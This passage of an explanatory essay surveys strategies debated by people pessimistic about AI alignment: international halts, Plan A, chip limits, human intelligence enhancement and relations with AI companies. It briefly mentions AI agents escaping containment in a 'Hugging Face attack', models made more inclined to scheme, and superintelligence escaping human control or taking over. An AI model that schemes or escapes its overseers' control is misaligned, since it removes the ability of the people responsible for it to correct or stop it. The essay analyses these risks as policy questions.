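People can also prepare for AI in case nobody stops it. Altman wants slower development partly so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. The programmer Vitalik Buterin has proposed "defensive acceleration", or developing defensive technology faster than what attackers could use. Companies that make DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and banks could check that customers are human. Power companies and stock exchanges could install automatic cut-offs to keep one failure from spreading.

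Protecting critical infrastructure takes the least cooperation, because a hospital or power company can protect itself without waiting for a treaty. It could make an early AI disaster survivable, which matters if governments will agree to a halt only after such a disaster, but it would not delay superintelligence. In Carlsmith's terms, it extends the safety range, because a better-protected world can cope with more capable AI.

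Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, especially against biological weapons. Defenders also have to imagine an attack before they can prepare for it. That may be possible for attacks by terrorists or by AI systems slightly better than today's, but a superintelligence could use methods that no human has thought of.

### "Death with dignity"

In *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, Yudkowsky argued that people who expect all of these measures to fail should not act as if they have nothing left to lose. The essay was published on April Fools' Day 2022, but its pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly not survive, and suggested that people aim to "die with dignity" by improving the odds as much as they could.

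He measures dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, which is worth about one bit of dignity. Raising it from 50% to 51% is worth only about 0.06 bits. Both changes save the same number of lives on average, so dignity is a poor measure for comparing the value of work in different situations. It is meant to give people a reason to keep working when success seems very unlikely. Someone who knows how much each available action would raise the chance of survival would choose the same action whether they were maximising dignity or the probability of survival.

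Yudkowsky argues against desperate plans because they usually depend on a comforting assumption. People tell themselves they are doomed unless the assumption is true, so they may as well act as if it were. Each new assumption makes the plan less likely to work, so a plan that needs three independent assumptions, each 10% likely to be true, has at most a 0.1% chance of working. MIRI likewise warns against "mentally living in a more-optimistic" world, and would rather people stay ready to use an unexpected breakthrough in the real one.

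The same reasoning counts against breaking the law. An attack on one AI company would leave the others running and could kill people. It would also make politicians, whose cooperation any halt requires, less willing to listen to people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky has called for governments to enforce a ban, with force if necessary, but opposes violence by individuals. Desperate people are also poor judges of whether an exception is justified, and a mistake could destroy the small chance of survival that remains.

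## The beliefs that divide pessimists

Pessimists who agree that alignment is on course to fail recommend different things. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt AI development now and then raise human intelligence. Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban. Byrnes expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually, whatever governments do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo would slow AI development but let AI reach the level of top human experts, so that it can help with alignment. His group, the AI Futures Project, recommends this course as "Plan A" in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*.

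Much of the disagreement comes from different answers to four questions:

| Question | One answer | Another answer | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long can a halt last? | Decades, if governments also dismantle the chip industry (a critic of Plan A) | Perhaps only a few years (Lifland) | Whether enhanced children could grow up in time |
| Does dangerous AI need much computing? | Largely yes (AI Futures Project) | No, mainly ideas (Byrnes) | Whether limits on chips are enough |
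| Could unenhanced people solve alignment? | Perhaps, with decades of research (Scher and colleagues) or AI's help (AI Futures Project) | No (Yudkowsky and Soares) | What people should do during a halt |
| Should anyone ever build superintelligence? | Yes, eventually (Yudkowsky, Soares and Lifland) | Never (Yampolskiy) | Whether the halt needs an exit |

### How long a halt can last

Eli Lifland, who worked on Plan A, guesses that an international deal has a 35–40% chance of collapsing or becoming badly weakened within five years. At a constant rate, that is 8–10% a year. Lifland attributes about half of that risk to outright collapse, which would be about 4% a year.

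Enhanced researchers would take about thirty years to raise and train, even if the methods already existed. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 55% chance of lasting that long (0.98³⁰). At 5% a year, the chance is 21%.

To see how this affects strategy, suppose a long plan halts AI for thirty years, after which enhanced researchers have an 80% chance of solving alignment. A short plan holds AI near human level for ten years and uses it for alignment research, with a 40% chance of success. If a collapse before either plan finishes means disaster, the overall chances of success are:

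| Yearly chance of collapse | Long plan with enhancement | Short plan with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59% | 36% |
| 2% | 44% | 33% |
| 5% | 17% | 24% |
| 9% | 5% | 16% |

The short plan becomes better than the long plan once the risk of collapse passes about 3.4% a year, but this threshold depends on how much AI can help. Someone who gives the short plan only a 10% chance of solving alignment should prefer the long plan until the risk reaches almost 10% a year. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept Lifland's estimate and still reject Plan A.

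A race also need not start as soon as an agreement ends. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic proposed destroying many of the existing AI chips and the factories that make them, and expected this to give governments 10 to 20 years to revive a failed deal. If it gave them 15, the agreement would have to survive only the first 15 of the long plan's 30 years. With a 5% risk of collapse each year, the plan's chance of success would then rise from 17% to 37%. The short plan could not use this protection, because it needs the chips.

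Kokotajlo thought this proposal might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would have a much bigger advantage in a world with few other chips. The critic answered that spies would probably find the project, and that most of its chips would wear out in about five years.

### Whether dangerous AI needs much computing

If Byrnes is right that superintelligence mainly requires ideas, controlling chips can delay it but not prevent it. One reader of *AI 2040* therefore wanted governments to restrict who may learn about advances in AI. Researchers have made much of their progress by publishing their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their findings, partly so that they gain less from doing research. Romeo Dean, another of the plan's creators, has since conceded that most of the slowdown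 in research would have to come from regulation.

Secrecy can also weaken the deal. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, each could secretly use it on a small number of chips. The deal would then hold only if both were too afraid of superintelligence to build it.

People who think computing matters more than algorithms can hope for a long delay from limits on chips alone. A contributor to *AI 2040* from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, thought that severe limits on chip supply could often cause a delay of 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. A delay that long could not happen if algorithms kept improving at the usual rate of threefold a year. After 15 years they would be about 14 million times as efficient, and a single H100 could do the work of a 10²⁴ FLOP training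 run in little over a minute. The estimate therefore holds only if a chip shortage also slows the discovery of algorithms, which is plausible if most new ideas need large experiments.

### What people should do with the time

Kokotajlo sees human enhancement as only one of several ways to prepare for superintelligence. Others include better public reasoning, reliable lie detectors, and rules that make developers prove their AI is safe. Like Byrnes, he doubts that more intelligent people would be more cautious.

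A critic replied that researchers might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, lie detectors would not make up for that lack of understanding. The critic wanted to raise the whole population's intelligence by three standard deviations and let the smarter population decide what to do about AI. Kokotajlo answered that this would take at least forty years, because most parents would not use the technology until they had seen the first enhanced children grow up. A halt with a 5% risk of collapsing each year has a 13% chance of lasting forty years.

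Even if a halt were perfectly stable, pessimists would still disagree about when to end it. Lifland would aim to build superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangerous. Yampolskiy would accept those dangers indefinitely rather than build it.

### Stop now or at human level

Scher and colleagues want to stop now partly because nobody can predict when AI will become superintelligent. If the dangerous level is unknown, an attempt to stop just below it may come too late.

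Plan A starts with a pause of about a year, then lets AI improve slowly until it matches top human experts after about five years. Developers would build superintelligence about five years later, but only if they were very confident that they could align it. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China.

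Lifland mainly argues that any deal may fail early, so people should get as much useful work as possible out of AI while the deal lasts. If a deal collapsed after three years, Plan A would have given researchers three years of help from improving models and let them study systems closer to those that might take over. An immediate halt would have given them the same three years with weaker help. Better AI might also help governments keep the deal working, for example by improving inspections.

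Supporters of an immediate halt argue that a rule against training new models is much simpler than Plan A, which requires officials to keep judging which advances are safe. The critic who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use. In this scenario, American regulators are busy with other complaints, and rivals copy the method before anyone notices that it may make models more inclined to scheme. The critic doubted that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Lifland agrees that an immediate halt would be harder to get wrong at first, but points out that officials would have to make the same judgements whenever development resumed.

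AI also might not stay at human level. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a reader's objection that millions of AIs as good as top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040.

Plan A would also make a collapse more dangerous, because it lets computing power grow while software progress pauses. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In Cotra's model, the speed of research depends equally on labour and computing power. If AI did all the labour, 100 times as many chips would supply 100 times as much of both, and research could go 100 times as fast. At that speed, a year's progress would take less than four days, although research would slow as new ideas got harder to find. Plan A addresses this danger partly by putting data centres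 where rival governments could easily bomb them.

The AI of late 2026 gives both sides some support. METR has tentatively found that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that AI labour is worth having. But people could still use much of that labour after an immediate halt by running existing models. The remaining questions are how much more the next few generations of models would add and whether they would help with the parts of alignment researchers find hardest.

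Stopping at human level also requires someone to recognise that level in time. METR's time-horizon estimates could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed to contain agents well before AI could match human experts at most real work, whereas Plan A requires every company's controls to hold for years against more capable systems.

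The two plans would now start at nearly the same time. Lifland and the other forecasters expect that in 2027 AI will be better at research than the best human teams. If they are right, even fast negotiations might not finish before AI reaches the level at which Plan A would hold it. Supporters of both plans therefore need governments to start registering chips and preparing inspections immediately. If a halt became possible before AI reached that level, the difficulty of recognising the level would be a strong reason to halt immediately, unless the agreement looked likely to collapse within a few years.

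### Wei Dai's case for delay

Some pessimists proposed delaying AI long before this debate. In 2011 Wei Dai suggested using cloning or embryo selection to create many people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until they grew up. Dai had favoured intelligence amplification since 2004, and credits the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge with discussing it in 1993. In a later post, Dai estimated that von Neumann clones would cost about $10 million each, or $100 billion for 10,000. A commenter objected that nobody could clone humans, and that attempts would cause many miscarriages and early deaths.

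In December 2025 Dai revisited why so few people had pursued the idea. One reason was that Dai had left the argument to Justin Shovelain, whose document proposing intelligence amplification first had persuaded most of its two dozen or so readers. Dai doesn't know what happened to that effort. Dai suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a friendly AI discouraged it, but admits to having no direct evidence.

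Yudkowsky had not ruled out human enhancement. In a paper that Dai quoted at the time, he said he was not strongly confident that friendly AI would be easier or safer, and that he might "switch jobs" if a better method appeared. Benson-Tilsen suggests another explanation, that people thought MIRI was already working on enhancement. Some had told him so when he said the field needed more staff and money.

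Dai argues that MIRI's plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team could miss what Dai calls "illegible" safety problems, dangers that the people deciding whether to launch an AI cannot see. The team would also have had to settle ethical questions on which most philosophers disagree. These arguments support delay even for someone optimistic about alignment.

Several participants now concede part of Dai's case. Habryka said human intelligence augmentation and similar strategies "now look like much better bets", though he thought Yudkowsky had been open about his uncertainty. Benson-Tilsen said he had been wrong to think his own efforts were better spent on friendly AI, and agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about solving it. He still thought using a limited AI to end the danger might have been right if researchers had found a method that survived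 thorough scrutiny. Byrnes conceded less, and expects that more geniuses would mostly speed up the race.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since moved close to the position Dai held in 2011. But Dai suspects that MIRI is overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is.

In 2022, *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* made a similar complaint about MIRI, asking why an institute so sure that alignment would fail did not discuss alternatives such as international cooperation to build only narrow AI. One commenter thought MIRI had considered a ban and found it practically impossible, since governments had not even banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. A year later, MIRI made a halt its main goal. Another commenter, on *Wei Dai's Shortform*, says they have doubted since the early 1990s that any usefully long pause is feasible, and have only become less hopeful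 about other solutions.

### Working with AI companies

Pessimists also disagree about whether to help the companies they want to stop. In 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its alignment plan, even though they disagreed with the plan. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs.

Soares took a harder line on 18 November 2026, when he signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Yampolskiy, Aguirre and Hendrycks also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

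Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, made the more specific charges that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Opponents of regulation and people who want stricter laws can equally agree with that wording, so the signatures show shared distrust of Anthropic, not shared support for a halt.

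Anthropic had answered similar criticism earlier that autumn. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that after a researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that in October, Amodei defended the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for others.

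Both sides could be right about the safeguards, because a company can be safer than its rivals and still be far from able to control a superintelligence. The case for competing in order to raise standards depends on whether better standards can solve the problem. Ellen, who thinks AGI cannot be controlled, argues that founding a safety-minded competitor sped up AGI so much that no later safety work could make up for it.

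The same beliefs affect whether a pessimist should work at such a company. Suppose safety staff increase the company's chance of aligning superintelligence by a tenth, but also reassure politicians, which lowers the chance of a halt from 20% to 18%. Suppose also that a halt gives people a 60% chance of avoiding disaster. Someone who gives alignment a 30% chance without a halt should want the staff there, because they raise the overall chance of avoiding disaster from 36% to about 38%. Someone who gives alignment a 1% chance should not, because the staff lower the overall chance from about 13% to 12%.
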